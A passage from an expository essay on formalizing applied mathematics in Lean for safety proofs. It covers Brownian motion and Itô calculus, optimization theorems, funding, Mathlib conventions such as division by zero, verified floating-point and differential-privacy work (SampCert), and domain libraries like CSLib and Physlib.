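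The certificate x² still works, but computing its average growth requires Itô's lemma, the chain rule for paths as rough as these. Ordinary calculus gives the change in x² as 2x dx. Itô's lemma adds 0.1113² dt, or about 0.0124 dt, for the roughness. The pull back towards the set temperature can only reduce x², so x² rises by at most 0.0124 per hour on average. The bound on the chance of reaching 5 degrees within a day becomes

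24 × 0.0124 / 25 ≈ 1.2%.

This bound covers the whole day, including the time between hourly readings, but it misses the 1% target. A better certificate is x⁴. By Itô's lemma, its average growth per hour is −0.893·x⁴ + 0.0744·x², which never exceeds 0.00155. Since x⁴ is 625 at 5 degrees, the bound falls to 24 × 0.00155 / 625, about 0.006%.

To check this in Lean, the engineer needs Brownian motion, an integral with respect to it, Itô's lemma and a continuous-time maximal inequality. The Brownian motion project initially aimed to supply the first and has since begun work on the other three.

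*Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2025) describes Brownian motion as arguably one of the most important random processes and as a modelling tool in fields such as physics, biology and finance. Its four authors work or study at universities and research institutes in France, Germany and Canada. Brownian motion is useful to engineers, but it is also central to probability theory, which made it attractive to people with no particular application in mind.

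Degenne and Peter Pfaffelhuber first discussed the goal in about 2023. They outlined it in *Formalizing Brownian motion* (27 April 2024), but the work stalled because they had other commitments. In 2025 they decided to open the project to anyone who wanted to help. Degenne wrote a blueprint of about 40 pages, working a few hours at a time over three weeks. It divided the proof into small lemmas and showed how they depended on one another. The first volunteers claimed lemmas on 13 June (Marion, *Tasks and claims*, 2025), and the Lean proofs were done three weeks later.

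The construction has two main steps. First, the modeller specifies the distribution of the process at every finite set of times, and Kolmogorov's extension theorem combines these distributions into one probability measure covering all times, provided that they agree wherever they overlap. This doesn't guarantee continuous paths, so the second step uses the Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem, which gives a version of the process with continuous paths if there is a suitable bound on how much the process moves over short periods. Brownian motion meets this condition because the average fourth power of its change between times s and t is 3(t − s)², and the exponent 2 is greater than 1.

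Degenne wrote afterwards that several people had wanted to join and were surprised to find the work already finished. On this topic, at least, more people wanted to help than the work required, contrary to what one would expect from the incentive argument for mathematics that engineers need.

#### Moving it into Mathlib

Getting the material into Mathlib took much longer than proving it. *Mathlib PRs* (Degenne, 2025) lists more than sixty pull requests between July 2025 and February 2026, including some for the next phase of the project. Many contained only a lemma or two. Degenne split one request of 1,000 lines, on a theorem that implies Gaussian distributions have finite moments, into several pieces. Another, on covering a space with small balls, had to wait because someone else had already submitted similar definitions. That earlier submission was not approved until November, four months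 later, and the contributors could not submit their proof of continuous paths before then.

By December, Mathlib included new definitions that let users reason directly about random variables. Its probability theory had focused on measures, and Degenne and colleagues had found it cumbersome to work with random variables without returning to measure theory. These additions should help anyone who models uncertain quantities, whether or not they use Brownian motion.

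Mathlib also contains a description of Brownian motion at finitely many times, in *Finite dimensional distributions of Brownian motion*. A copy of that page stored in June 2026 says Kolmogorov's extension theorem is "not in Mathlib yet". The comment may be out of date, but if it is accurate, Mathlib still lacked the theorem a year after the public phase began, even though Degenne and Pfaffelhuber had formalized it before then.

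#### Towards Itô's lemma

In July 2025 Degenne proposed Itô's lemma as the next goal and predicted that this phase would be slower. Kexing Ying soon suggested a definition, only a few lines long, for one of the integrals the lemma would need, taken against a measure that can have negative values. It split the measure into its positive and negative parts, integrated against each, and subtracted. Sébastien Gouëzel replied, "Please don't," because measures with real or complex values are special cases of vector-valued measures, and he preferred a single general theory to separate hacks. Yoh Tanimoto had also been considering the general approach but expected it to take considerable work.

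*Stochastic integrals in Lean* (2026), the slides for a project meeting on 30 January, shows that the general theory was still being developed. Gouëzel was working on the measures, while Tanimoto and Oliver Butterley had submitted pull requests for the integral. Doob's inequalities in continuous time were in progress. The Doob–Meyer decomposition, which the project's definition of the stochastic integral requires, was "basically not started". In the abstract of a June talk for the University of Cambridge (2026), Degenne described stochastic integrals as the project's next step, which was under way.

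That month an independent researcher published a narrower version, *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (Coelho, 2026), which constructs the integral for Brownian motion alone, over a bounded period, and proves that the integral is itself a martingale. The heating example fits these restrictions because it runs for 24 hours and is driven by Brownian motion. For Brownian motion alone, the Doob–Meyer decomposition can be avoided because the quantity it would supply is the elapsed time.

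Coelho built on Mathlib and the Brownian motion package but did the work outside Mathlib. By July, the *BrownianMotion* entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index, listed one dependent package, a library for financial mathematics. The Brownian motion package seems to have been used in finance before it was used in safety engineering.

### Dvořák's optimization theorems

Martin Dvořák's doctoral thesis, *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026), presents four repositories built on Mathlib, two of which concern optimization. One deals with linear programming, the minimization of a linear cost subject to linear inequalities, and the other with valued constraint satisfaction.

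The linear programming work includes several versions of a theorem by Farkas that is directly relevant to certificates. Suppose two heaters share a circuit that can supply 4 kilowatts, and a controller keeps their combined draw within that limit. An engineer wants to show that the first heater can never draw 3 kilowatts or more while the second draws 2 or more. Writing a and b for the two loads, the dangerous state would require

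a + b ≤ 4, a ≥ 3, b ≥ 2.

Adding the last two inequalities gives a + b ≥ 5, which contradicts the first. With hundreds of inequalities, the right combination is harder to find, but a proof assistant can still check it by arithmetic. Farkas's theorem guarantees that such a combination exists whenever the inequalities have no solution. The engineer can check a particular combination without the theorem, but needs it to know that the method will never fail because no such combination exists. Dvořák also extended the theory to problems in which some coefficients are infinite.

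His main theorem on valued constraint satisfaction shows that when the allowed cost functions have a kind of symmetry, the standard linear relaxation is tight, meaning that its optimal cost equals that of the original problem. For a hard scheduling or allocation problem that meets this condition, an engineer can find the lowest possible cost by solving the relaxation, which is much easier.

The *Annals of Formalized Mathematics* accepted the paper on linear programming in September 2025. Dvořák says the constraint satisfaction work "was never published academically", though he does not say whether he submitted it anywhere. Both counted towards his doctorate, so he did receive academic credit for work on applied foundations. He had no comparable academic reason to do the extra work of putting them into Mathlib once the theorems were proved.

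He may not have wanted to. In the thesis he generally chose definitions close to those in textbooks, even when this made his proofs harder, so that readers could trust them. All four repositories use the version of Mathlib from 1 April 2025, almost a year before he completed the thesis. Fixing the version keeps a thesis reproducible, but Baanen and colleagues warn that code written for one version may not compile with a later one, and that authors who cannot keep up may become unable to contribute their results to Mathlib.

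The Brownian motion contributors made the opposite choice. Degenne told newcomers that everything in the project should eventually be in Mathlib, "and sooner is better than later". He had several experienced people to share the work, whereas Dvořák wrote nearly all of the optimization code himself. This difference in staffing probably mattered at least as much as any judgement about which subject was more mathematical.

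Two projects are not many, but they suggest a more limited form of the incentive argument. Mathlib does grow towards applied needs where probabilists or other mathematicians want the same material. Proofs can then appear within weeks, although review and integration may take a year or more. Stochastic calculus could reach Mathlib this way over the next few years if the project continues. There is much less reason to expect a certificate rule or a theory of controllers to arrive the same way, because no group of mathematicians needs them for its own work.

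### Who pays for formalization?

If volunteers and academics won't build applied foundations on their own, someone could pay them to. Formalization receives far more money than it did when Mathlib began, and most of the large gifts come from philanthropists interested in mathematics and AI.

The Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, started in 2023 with donations including $5 million from Simons Foundation International, according to the Simons Foundation. In 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million to the nonprofit and Mathlib. His gift created the Mathlib Initiative at Renaissance Philanthropy.

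The Mathlib Initiative pays for the library's general upkeep and expansion. Its *Roadmap* for October 2025 to September 2026 lists its long-term goals as a comprehensive library of mathematics at all levels, large collaborative projects, better documentation and integration with AI. These goals allow for applied mathematics but don't single it out. The Initiative's staff work within Mathlib's existing community of maintainers and reviewers, so the funding does not by itself change how that community chooses subjects, though it could help applied contributors by shortening the wait for a review.

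XTX Markets is also the founding donor of the AI for Math Fund, which Renaissance Philanthropy runs. The Fund awarded $18 million to 29 projects in its first round and has announced a further $13 million. It aims to speed up mathematical discovery, and two of its best-known grants went to number theory. MIT News reports that David Roe and Andrew Sutherland, who received a first-round grant, will connect Mathlib to a number theory database of L-functions and modular forms. Imperial College London's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics* announced support for Buzzard's work on formalizing modern research.

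Tom Kalil, who heads Renaissance Philanthropy, expects wider benefits. He said in Imperial College London's announcement that collaboration between mathematicians and computer scientists could strengthen hardware and software security. When Renaissance Philanthropy announced the additional $13 million, he said the Fund was inspiring computer science, physics and quantum science to invest more in formalization. On that account, the applied fields would fund that work themselves.

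The Brownian motion project needed little dedicated funding. Degenne and colleagues acknowledge one grant, which partly funded Pfaffelhuber. Salaried academics and volunteers in their free time did most of the remaining work, which is possible when people want to do it anyway.

Companies pay for applied proofs more directly, if a product depends on them. According to Lean's developers, Amazon Web Services used Mathlib extensively to verify the differential privacy algorithms that run in one of its commercial services. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. StarkWare relied on Mathlib to verify its programming language, Cairo. These projects show that Mathlib can supply much of the mathematics that applied proofs need. But Amazon put its work in its own library, SampCert, and a company has little commercial reason to spend further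 months rewriting such code to meet Mathlib's standards.

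## Does research mathematics have the right form for applied proofs?

An engineer who finds the right theorem in Mathlib still has to apply it. How easy that is depends on how contributors phrase definitions and theorems. The Lean community has written down the values that guide them: general definitions, weak hypotheses, strong conclusions, and classical rather than constructive reasoning. The community means these values to make the library as useful as possible, but they suit some users better than others.

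### General definitions

Mathlib's contributors try to define each concept once for every case anyone might need, while textbook authors usually define it for the cases their book covers. The Lean community gives the example of calculus, which in Mathlib also works over the p-adic numbers. Number theorists use these number systems all the time, but heating engineers never need them. There is one system for each prime p, in which two numbers are close if a high power of p divides their difference.

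An engineer still benefits from the generality. The definition of a derivative that covers p-adic numbers also covers functions of one temperature, ten temperatures, or a whole temperature profile along a pipe. Mathlib's probability theory starts from measures, so it treats continuous and discrete random quantities alike. The heating proof therefore covers both normally distributed disturbances and rare jumps, without separate proofs for integrals and sums.

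Generality makes statements harder to read. An engineer who looks up the derivative finds a definition about maps between normed spaces over a normed field. Lean can usually check automatically that the real numbers qualify, but the engineer has to understand the general statement to know that it is the right one.

Adding a simpler definition to Mathlib alongside each general one would scale badly, as Oliver Nash explained in *Mathlib as a source of definitions* (Chow, 2025), a discussion in the Lean community's chat. If a lemma has five assumptions and each can be written in two equivalent ways, the lemma has 2⁵ = 32 equivalent versions. If Mathlib contains only one, a user may have a 3% chance of finding the version they need, and will otherwise have to convert their assumptions first. Some concepts in Mathlib do have several linked definitions, but Johan Commelin thought that settling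 on one had so far helped to keep the library coherent.

### Weak hypotheses and division by zero

When a contributor removes an unnecessary assumption from a theorem, nobody who uses the theorem has to prove that assumption. This matters even more in a safety proof than in pure mathematics, because some of the assumptions are claims about the world. The heating bound relies only on assumptions about the mean, variance and independence of the disturbances. If the maximal inequality applied only to normally distributed noise, someone would also have to justify assuming that disturbances from doors, sunshine and visitors are normally distributed.

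Some hypotheses in Mathlib are weak because of a convention. A Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type, and in Mathlib any number divided by zero is zero. The rule

(a + b)/c = a/c + b/c

then holds for every c, so nobody has to show that c isn't zero before using it. James Hanson, in the discussion where Nash made his argument, listed 1/0 = 0 among Mathlib's departures from ordinary mathematics. He described such departures as philosophical and aesthetic shortcomings rather than practical ones.

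In a specification, though, the convention that x/0 = 0 can cause practical problems. Suppose three generators serve a town that needs 30 megawatts, and an engineer requires that demand divided by the number of working generators never exceed 10 megawatts. If all three fail, the formula gives 30/0 = 0, so a total blackout meets the specification. The engineer should also have required at least one working generator, but the kernel will accept a proof without that condition.

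Subtraction of natural numbers has a similar trap, because 3 − 5 is 0 in Lean. If an engineer records supply and demand as natural numbers and defines the reserve as supply minus demand, the reserve can never be negative, however large the shortfall. Baanen and colleagues call this a common mistake and describe a prototype linter, a program that warns about suspicious code, to catch it. Downstream projects can use all of Mathlib's linters, so applied users may benefit from this one too. They probably need it more than mathematicians do, because a mistake of this kind can make a safety property easier to prove, and then nobody gets stuck on the proof and discovers the mistake.

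### Strong conclusions

The Lean community gives existence proofs as an example of where a stronger conclusion is possible. If a contributor can show that the set of objects with some property has positive measure, Mathlib will include that result rather than the weaker one that such an object exists. Suppose an engineer learns that some sequence of disturbances would push the room 5 degrees from its set temperature. That sequence might have probability zero, in which case it wouldn't matter to a specification that permits a 1% chance of failure, but a set of such sequences with positive probability could.

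But a positive probability might be one in a trillion, and the engineer needs to compare it with 1%. Applied users often want conclusions that are strong in another sense, with explicit constants and rates. An analyst may be satisfied knowing that an approximation converges, but a control engineer has to know how far off it is after ten steps.

Mathlib has very few theorems about the accuracy or stability of numerical methods. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, searched the roughly 182,000 lines of Mathlib that begin a theorem or lemma. (Mathlib's statistics page gives a higher total, presumably because it includes theorems that Lean generates automatically.) They found 13 about finite precision, sensitivity to errors in the data, stability or convergence in numerical methods. All 13 were in two files, one on an experimental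 model of machine arithmetic and one on the error of the trapezoidal rule, which estimates the area under a curve. The count excludes 104 definitions and theorems about matrix algorithms that assume exact arithmetic. A keyword search can miss relevant theorems, but it would have to miss a large number to change this conclusion.

### Classical reasoning

Classical mathematicians assume that every statement is either true or false, even if nobody can find out which. Constructive mathematicians do without this assumption, so when they prove that an object exists, the proof contains a method for finding it. The Lean community says it sides with the classical majority because most current research isn't constructive, many results don't hold constructively, and constructive proofs are often longer and harder. It also says that Mathlib makes "almost no effort to have computable definitions".

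Mathlib's classical logic causes engineers few problems, since their textbooks use it too. Its real numbers cause problems when engineers want to run something, because a real number can have infinitely many digits and no program can decide in general whether two real numbers are equal. An engineer can write the thermostat's rule, "subtract 0.2·x", as a formula about Mathlib's real numbers and prove theorems about it, but Lean won't compile the formula into a program. Someone has to write a second version using numbers that a computer can store, and prove how far its results can differ from those of the first.

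Projects that need both versions have to keep them apart. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a project to formalize neural networks in Lean that has separate layers for fast machine numbers that users must trust, an executable model of 32-bit arithmetic, and models of rounding for proofs.

A certificate that someone has already found takes less work, because Lean can often check it using exact arithmetic on fractions.

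### A controller that rounds

The heating proof assumed that the controller calculates its correction exactly. Suppose instead that rounding shifts the next temperature by an amount r, which depends only on the current state and is never larger than e in either direction:

x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + r(x(t)) + w(t), with |r(x)| ≤ e.

The certificate is still V(x) = x². Given the history, r(x(t)) is a constant just as x(t) is, so the cross terms with w(t) vanish as before. Writing x and r for the two constants,

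E[V(x(t+1)) | history] = (0.8·x + r)² + 0.01 ≤ 0.64·x² + 1.6·|x|·e + e² + 0.01.

The term 1.6·|x|·e is new, and it grows with the deviation. But the controller also removes 0.36·x² each hour, which grows faster. Completing the square gives

1.6·|x|·e − 0.36·x² = 1.78·e² − 0.36·(|x| − 2.22·e)² ≤ 1.78·e²,

with the constants rounded to two decimals. Adding the remaining e²,

E[V(x(t+1)) | history] ≤ V(x(t)) + 0.01 + 2.78·e².

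The certificate rule now applies with c = 0.01 + 2.78·e². If the controller rounds its correction to the nearest fiftieth of a degree, e is 0.01 and the bound on the chance of reaching 5 degrees within a day becomes

24 × (0.01 + 0.000278) / 25 ≈ 0.0099,

or 0.99%, up from 0.96%. The controller still meets its 1% specification, and this certificate would tolerate an e of up to about 0.0122.

The result relies on the easily overlooked assumption that r depends only on the current state. If the rounding could also depend on the disturbance, for instance because it happened after the disturbance arrived, the product of r and w(t) might not average zero. This could add as much as 2 × 0.1 × e, or 0.002, to the expected value each hour. The bound would rise to about 1.18%, and the proof would fail.

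The bound on e is the only new kind of fact in the derivation. It depends on how the controller's chip stores numbers, so it has to come from a theory of machine arithmetic. The rest is algebra and the probability theory that the original proof already used.

Such a theory now exists in Lean, outside Mathlib. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) is one of three Lean libraries for floating-point arithmetic that appeared in 2026. Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits and a movable point, and the gap between neighbouring numbers widens as they get larger. One of FloatLib's central theorems is that rounding to the nearest such number changes a value by at most half the gap. In the common 32-bit format, the rounding error for a correction of up to 1 degree is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The computer also can't store the factor 0.2 exactly in binary, but even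 with that error included, e stays below 10⁻⁷ and has a negligible effect on the 0.96%.

No single e covers every temperature, because the gaps widen. The heating proof needs an e only for deviations below 5 degrees, since the sequence can stop once the deviation reaches 5 degrees.

Overflow requires more care. A calculation whose result is too large for the format can return infinity, and an invalid one returns NaN ("not a number"). FloatLib has a function that converts machine numbers to Mathlib's real numbers, so that users can apply Mathlib's theorems to them. The function returns zero for infinity and NaN, because neither has a real counterpart. In the heated room, zero is the best possible deviation, so a specification that doesn't exclude these values would count them as perfect control. George and colleagues therefore assume in their theorems that the values are finite, and anyone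 who uses the theorems has to prove that they are.

A larger controller may perform thousands of operations, and then someone has to work out how the errors accumulate. Fountoulakis and colleagues are building a Lean library, VSCL, with bounds on the accumulated error for standard matrix algorithms. The bounds assume that no operation overflows or underflows (produces a result too close to zero for the format). Connecting them to the arithmetic of real chips is future work.

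Testing is a poor substitute for such bounds. Fountoulakis and colleagues examined the five best entries in a 2026 competition for fast programs that factor matrices. All five had passed every accuracy test in the competition, and the winner ran 107 times faster than the standard routine. On 1,050 further test cases from the competition's own generator, the winner failed 155 and each of the others failed at least three. The standard routine passed them all.

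### SampCert

SampCert, the Amazon project that verified differential privacy algorithms, is the best evidence that Mathlib's classical mathematics can support software in use. de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, describe how they built it. In its simplest form, differential privacy requires that for any two databases t and t′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

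P(M(t) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) · P(M(t′) ∈ S),

where M is the randomised procedure that releases a statistic. If ε is small, the output reveals little about whether any particular person is in the database.

The guarantee depends on adding noise with exactly the right distribution. Programs that approximated the noise with floating-point numbers have caused serious privacy breaches. SampCert avoids the problem by using whole-number versions of the Laplace and Gaussian distributions, which a computer can sample without rounding. de Medeiros and colleagues proved that their samplers produce exactly these distributions, and that adding enough Laplace noise gives the guarantee above, while adding enough Gaussian noise gives a related one. They also proved that the privacy losses from successive queries add up as expected. The proofs take more than 12,000 lines of Lean.

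#### The mathematics

The proof for Gaussian noise relies on mathematics that few programmers would expect to need. Place a bell curve of width σ on the number line with its peak at μ, and add up its heights at all the whole numbers. De Medeiros and colleagues needed to show that the total is never greater than when μ = 0. A result from Fourier analysis, the Poisson summation formula, turns the total into

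σ√(2π) · Σ exp(−2π²σ²k²) · cos(2πkμ),

where k runs over all whole numbers, positive and negative. No cosine exceeds 1, and all of them equal 1 when μ = 0, so the total can't be larger anywhere else.

Mathlib already contained the formula. SampCert also uses measure theory, number theory, results on infinite sums and several standard probability inequalities from Mathlib. Leonardo de Moura says in his slides for *Verified Collaboration* (de Moura, 2025) that "SampCert would not exist without Mathlib". He worked at Amazon and led Lean's development, so he had reasons to promote both. De Medeiros and colleagues more cautiously say they know of no simple proof for Gaussian noise that avoids the Fourier analysis.

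An earlier project, CertiPriv, gives de Moura's claim some support. This privacy library for Rocq has a rule for a discrete form of Gaussian noise, but anyone who uses it must first prove a difficult bound, similar to one that SampCert needed the Poisson formula to prove. According to de Medeiros and colleagues, CertiPriv has no complete example that uses the rule. Amazon could presumably have paid people to formalize the Fourier analysis from scratch, but that would have made the project much larger.

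#### From proof to running code

Mathlib's type for discrete probability distributions gives the probability of each outcome but no way to draw a sample, and Lean can't compile it. De Medeiros and colleagues therefore wrote a small language of four operations: return a value, run one step after another, draw a random byte, and repeat a step while a condition holds. Each operation has a mathematical meaning, defined with Mathlib's real numbers and used in the proofs, and a short C++ counterpart that a computer can run. Lean doesn't check the 57 lines of C++, so users have to trust them as well as the compiler.

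Amazon Web Services took another route for its own systems, using a program that translates the samplers from Lean into Dafny, a language for verified software, and then into Python. Amazon deployed only the samplers this way. De Medeiros and colleagues had also verified complete private queries, such as histograms, but these would have been harder to fit into Amazon's existing database software.

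The Python version of SampCert's Gaussian sampler ran more than twice as fast as an implementation by the algorithm's inventors. The sampler in IBM's diffprivlib library was faster when the noise had a small standard deviation, though it uses floating-point arithmetic for some of its constants. Its running time grows with the standard deviation, while SampCert's stays roughly constant. The proofs helped make SampCert fast. De Medeiros and colleagues had verified two methods of drawing Laplace noise, so they could let the program switch to whichever was faster. Both methods produce the same distribution, so the privacy proofs needed only superficial changes.

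#### How far the example carries over to world models

SampCert shows that a project can use noncomputable definitions and still produce fast, verified programs, if someone builds a layer that connects the two. It also shows that an applied proof can need results that mathematicians formalized for other reasons, such as the Poisson summation formula, which a library limited to obviously practical topics might well have left out.

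World models are harder in several respects. Privacy is a mathematical property of a program's output, so de Medeiros and colleagues had almost nothing physical to model. Their main assumption about the world is that the operating system supplies uniformly random bytes. A safety proof for the heated room, by contrast, relies on an equation for the building and concerns what happens to the building over 24 hours.

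SampCert also covers only countable sets of outcomes, whereas temperatures vary continuously. It avoids rounding by computing with whole numbers and fractions, which a controller with limited time and memory may be unable to do. De Medeiros and colleagues expected verifying floating-point samplers to be a significant challenge, partly because Lean then had little support for floating-point numbers. The libraries that appeared in 2026 provide some of the missing support.

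### Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs

Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs publishes contributions as separate articles, about half of which concern particular algorithms. An author can choose definitions that suit one algorithm, while a Mathlib contributor has to fit new definitions into a single library. Nash's lemma with 32 versions suggests a possible drawback of this freedom. Two articles can express the same idea differently, and anyone who wants to combine them has to convert between the two. The Archive also has strengths in pure mathematics. Baanen and colleagues, writing about Mathlib, acknowledge that the Archive still has the strongest library of complex analysis.

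Although the Archive has many articles on algorithms, Fountoulakis and colleagues found that only 12 of its 1,040 entries concern numerical methods. Most of these cover floating-point and interval arithmetic, and none analyses rounding errors in linear algebra. For Rocq, they counted 19 such packages out of 593. They counted theorems in Mathlib but whole entries and packages in the other two, so the figures don't show how far the Archive and Rocq are ahead of Mathlib.

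Some of the Isabelle work is close to what a world model needs. Fabian Immler verified a program that solves differential equations and returns a region guaranteed to contain the true solution, allowing for rounding and the error from using finite time steps. For a heated building without random disturbances, an engineer could use such a program to show that the temperature stays within its limits.

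Differential privacy is an exception to the contrast between the two cultures, because SampCert, the project built on the mathematicians' library, produced working software. Tetsuya Sato and Yasuhiko Minamide's formalization in Isabelle covers continuous distributions, which SampCert can't handle. But de Medeiros and colleagues report that the Isabelle library has no executable algorithms and leaves floating-point error to future work.

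Research mathematicians have written little numerical analysis for Mathlib, and the computer scientists who contribute to the Archive haven't written much more. This may simply be because few numerical analysts contribute to either library. Several of VSCL's developers have published on numerical linear algebra, and they are building their library on top of Mathlib rather than inside it.

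## What do separate domain libraries achieve, and what do they cost?

VSCL's developers import Mathlib and add the error bounds that numerical analysts need. Developers of a domain library could instead start from scratch, with their own definitions of numbers, sets and functions. They would have full control, but they would have to prove all the mathematics they needed, and other people would struggle to combine the results with other work. For example, many programming-language researchers have formalized some version of the lambda calculus, a simple model of computation, in Rocq. *Labelled Transition Systems (LTS)* (Montesi, 2025) reports that many of these efforts are incompatible, which frustrates people in the field.

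The main Lean projects for computer science, physics and chemical physics all import Mathlib.

### CSLib

Fabrizio Montesi offered his labelled transition systems to Mathlib on 16 June 2025. Patrick Massot asked whether he had mathematical applications in mind, and said there was plenty of room for a separate computer science library. Nine months earlier, someone had told Pieter Cuijpers (2024, *Labeled Transition Systems*) that the topic might fit better in a "CSLib", which did not yet exist. On 17 June Montesi said he would be happy to start such a library, and his repository dates from the same day.

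Its steering committee announced the official launch in February 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *Official Announcement*). The committee's six members come from universities, Amazon, Google DeepMind and the nonprofit that develops Lean. They raise money and set the general direction, while a separate team of five maintainers, led by Montesi, decides what goes into the code. One of these maintainers, Kim Morrison, also maintains Mathlib. The library is still small, and its whole repository took up 1.32 megabytes in February 2026.

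Transition systems are the part of CSLib closest to a world model. A simple model of an emergency generator has two states, idle and running. The action "start" takes it from idle to running, and "stop" takes it back. A more detailed model has two running states, one for drawing fuel from tank A and one for tank B. These models are bisimilar, which means that an engineer can pair their states (idle with idle, and running with both A and B) so that each model can match any step the other takes and the two end in paired states.

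Now suppose a valve jams whenever the generator uses tank B, so the generator can't stop. The detailed model still allows the same sequences of actions as the simple one (start, stop, start, stop and so on), because the generator might use tank A every time. But the two models are no longer bisimilar, since the simple generator can always stop once it is running. An engineer who compared only the sequences would miss the jam. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (Henson and Montesi, 2026) reports a Lean proof that bisimilarity is strictly finer than this comparison of sequences.

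Hennessy-Milner logic can express requirements such as "after every start, it is possible to stop". Montesi, Peressotti and Rademaker (2026), in *Hennessy-Milner Logic in CSLib, the Lean Computer Science Library*, proved that two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of this logic, provided that each action can lead from a given state to only finitely many states. An engineer can therefore prove such a requirement for a simple model and rely on it for a detailed one if the two models are bisimilar.

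These transition systems record which steps are possible but not how likely each one is, so they can't express the heated room's 1% limit. Montesi expects CSLib to include probabilistic versions later.

CSLib's founders also want to verify ordinary software. In their white paper, Montesi and seven co-authors describe Boole, a language between everyday code and Lean. Translators would turn programs in languages such as Rust or C++ into Boole, and another tool would turn each Boole program and its specification into statements to prove in Lean. In their example, a prototype generates four statements from a program with a loop that adds up numbers, and Lean's automation can prove all four.

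The program adds the numbers from 0 to n − 1, but it is captioned as adding the first n positive integers. For n = 4, it gives 6 rather than 10. The proof is valid because the formal specification matches the code, but no proof checker compares either with the English description.

Another example counts an algorithm's steps, which matters for a controller that has to react in time. A merge sort needs at most n·⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons to sort n items, or 24 for eight sensor readings. The programmer has to mark each comparison by hand, and the white paper acknowledges that the marks could be wrong. A missing mark would make the algorithm look faster than it is.

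CSLib's founders expect it to enable the verification of at least one substantial real system by the end of 2027. They cite seL4, an operating system kernel verified in Isabelle, as an example of the effort this used to take. Its proofs took more than 20 person-years, and the specification and proofs run to about 480,000 lines. The founders hope that AI provers and a stock of verified components will reduce that effort, but in February 2026 CSLib had only a few elementary algorithms.

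### Physics and chemistry

Physlib is the current name of PhysLean, which Joseph Tooby-Smith founded as HepLean to formalize high-energy physics. In February 2026, he announced plans to merge it with Alex Meiburg's QuantumInfo library and move it to the Lean community's organisation to prevent fragmentation (Tooby-Smith, 2026, *PhysLean moving again*). The merged library's page lists seven maintainers, including both men (Physlib, 2024). The compiled files grew from 118 megabytes for PhysLean in January to 174 for Physlib in June, presumably partly because of the merger.

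In *Scope*, a January 2025 discussion of what the physics library should cover, Tooby-Smith (2025) thought most people agreed on keeping physics separate from Mathlib. He wanted to include core theories such as relativity, quantum mechanics, classical mechanics and thermodynamics. He was less sure about fluid dynamics, plasma physics, biophysics and polymer physics, because their communities and techniques are different. An engineer modelling a heated building needs thermodynamics for the walls and fluid dynamics for the air, so the library might have covered only half of the model.

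Winston Yin, a cosmologist who is now one of the library's seven maintainers, asked why working physicists should care about formal proofs when they rely on heuristic arguments, rough estimates and simulations. Tooby-Smith replied that the library already contained research-level results, and that an author could state a heuristic step as an assumption of a theorem. He also thought good definitions could connect theory with programs and simulations, and he saw this as one difference from Mathlib.

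Stating a heuristic as an assumption is honest and suits safety proofs, because readers can see what to question. But the assumption's accuracy limits how useful the theorem is.

The chemical physics group that Steve Omohundro cited is Tyler Josephson's. It is a research group, without the maintainer teams of CSLib or Physlib. Its members used Mathlib to formalize two theories of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a surface. The simpler theory, Irving Langmuir's, applies to something like the charcoal in an air filter. Suppose the surface has identical sites that each hold one molecule. If θ is the fraction of sites in use and p is the gas pressure, molecules arrive at a rate a·p·(1 − θ) and leave at a rate d·θ. When the two rates balance,

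θ = K·p/(1 + K·p), where K = a/d.

The formula fails if molecules never leave the surface (d = 0). The balance then requires a full surface, θ = 1, but Mathlib defines a/0 as 0, so the formula gives θ = 0. Lean will not accept a proof until the author assumes that d isn't zero. The author therefore has to notice the problem, unlike in the blackout example, where division by zero made a bad specification easier to satisfy.

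Josephson asked Tooby-Smith whether the physics library would cover Flory–Huggins theory, which describes polymers in solution. This theory is closer to a working device than anything in CSLib, because its symbols stand for measurable quantities. But polymer physics was on Tooby-Smith's list of doubtful subjects, so applied contributors can face the same question of scope at a domain library as at Mathlib.

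### What specialists gain

Separate domain libraries help most clearly with reviewing. Massot predicted that putting Montesi's subject into Mathlib would lead to many stalled pull requests and frustrate everybody. Within eight months, CSLib's contributors had formalized a theory of concurrent processes and used it to prove the Hennessy–Milner theorem. Nobody seems to have published waiting times that would allow a fair comparison with Mathlib, but Cuijpers and Montesi had both tried to interest the Mathlib community first.

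Specialists can also catch errors that other reviewers would miss. *Maintainer team for PhysLean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) proposed that maintainers review contributions for physical correctness as well as style. A theorem about an equation with the wrong sign can be mathematically valid, and a mathematician might not notice that the equation describes a building that heats up when someone opens a window in winter.

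A separate library can also have definitions that suit its field. Mathlib's contributors make little effort to have computable definitions, whereas Henson and Montesi prioritize them. Mathlib defines an infinite type as one that can't be matched one-to-one with a finite set. A program that assigns identifiers to devices on a network needs more, because it must produce an unused identifier whenever a new device connects. CSLib's definition therefore includes a function that takes any finite set and returns something outside it. Henson and Montesi also linked this definition to Mathlib's, so people can still use theorems about infinite types.

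Chris Henson, one of CSLib's maintainers, doubts he would have experimented with automation as much inside Mathlib. CSLib's contributors choose definitions that suit grind, a Lean tactic that finds many routine proofs automatically. Henson and Montesi report that one formalization of a programming language is about 45% shorter than the Rocq version they modelled it on. They acknowledge that performance, readability and stability are harder to compare than length.

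### Automata in two libraries

An automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between states. Mathlib already had automata when CSLib began, but they didn't suit everyone who wanted to use them.

Mathlib's definition of an automaton includes a set of accepting states, and the automaton accepts an input if it is in one of them after the last symbol. This doesn't work for a traffic light, which should run forever and so has no last symbol. Computer scientists have several conditions for accepting infinite runs. Büchi's condition requires a run to visit accepting states infinitely often, which can express the requirement that the light must keep turning green. Other conditions need more than a single set of states. Chou (2025) explains in *Automata theory in Lean4* that he moved the accepting states out of the definition so that he could use the same constructions for finite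 and infinite inputs.

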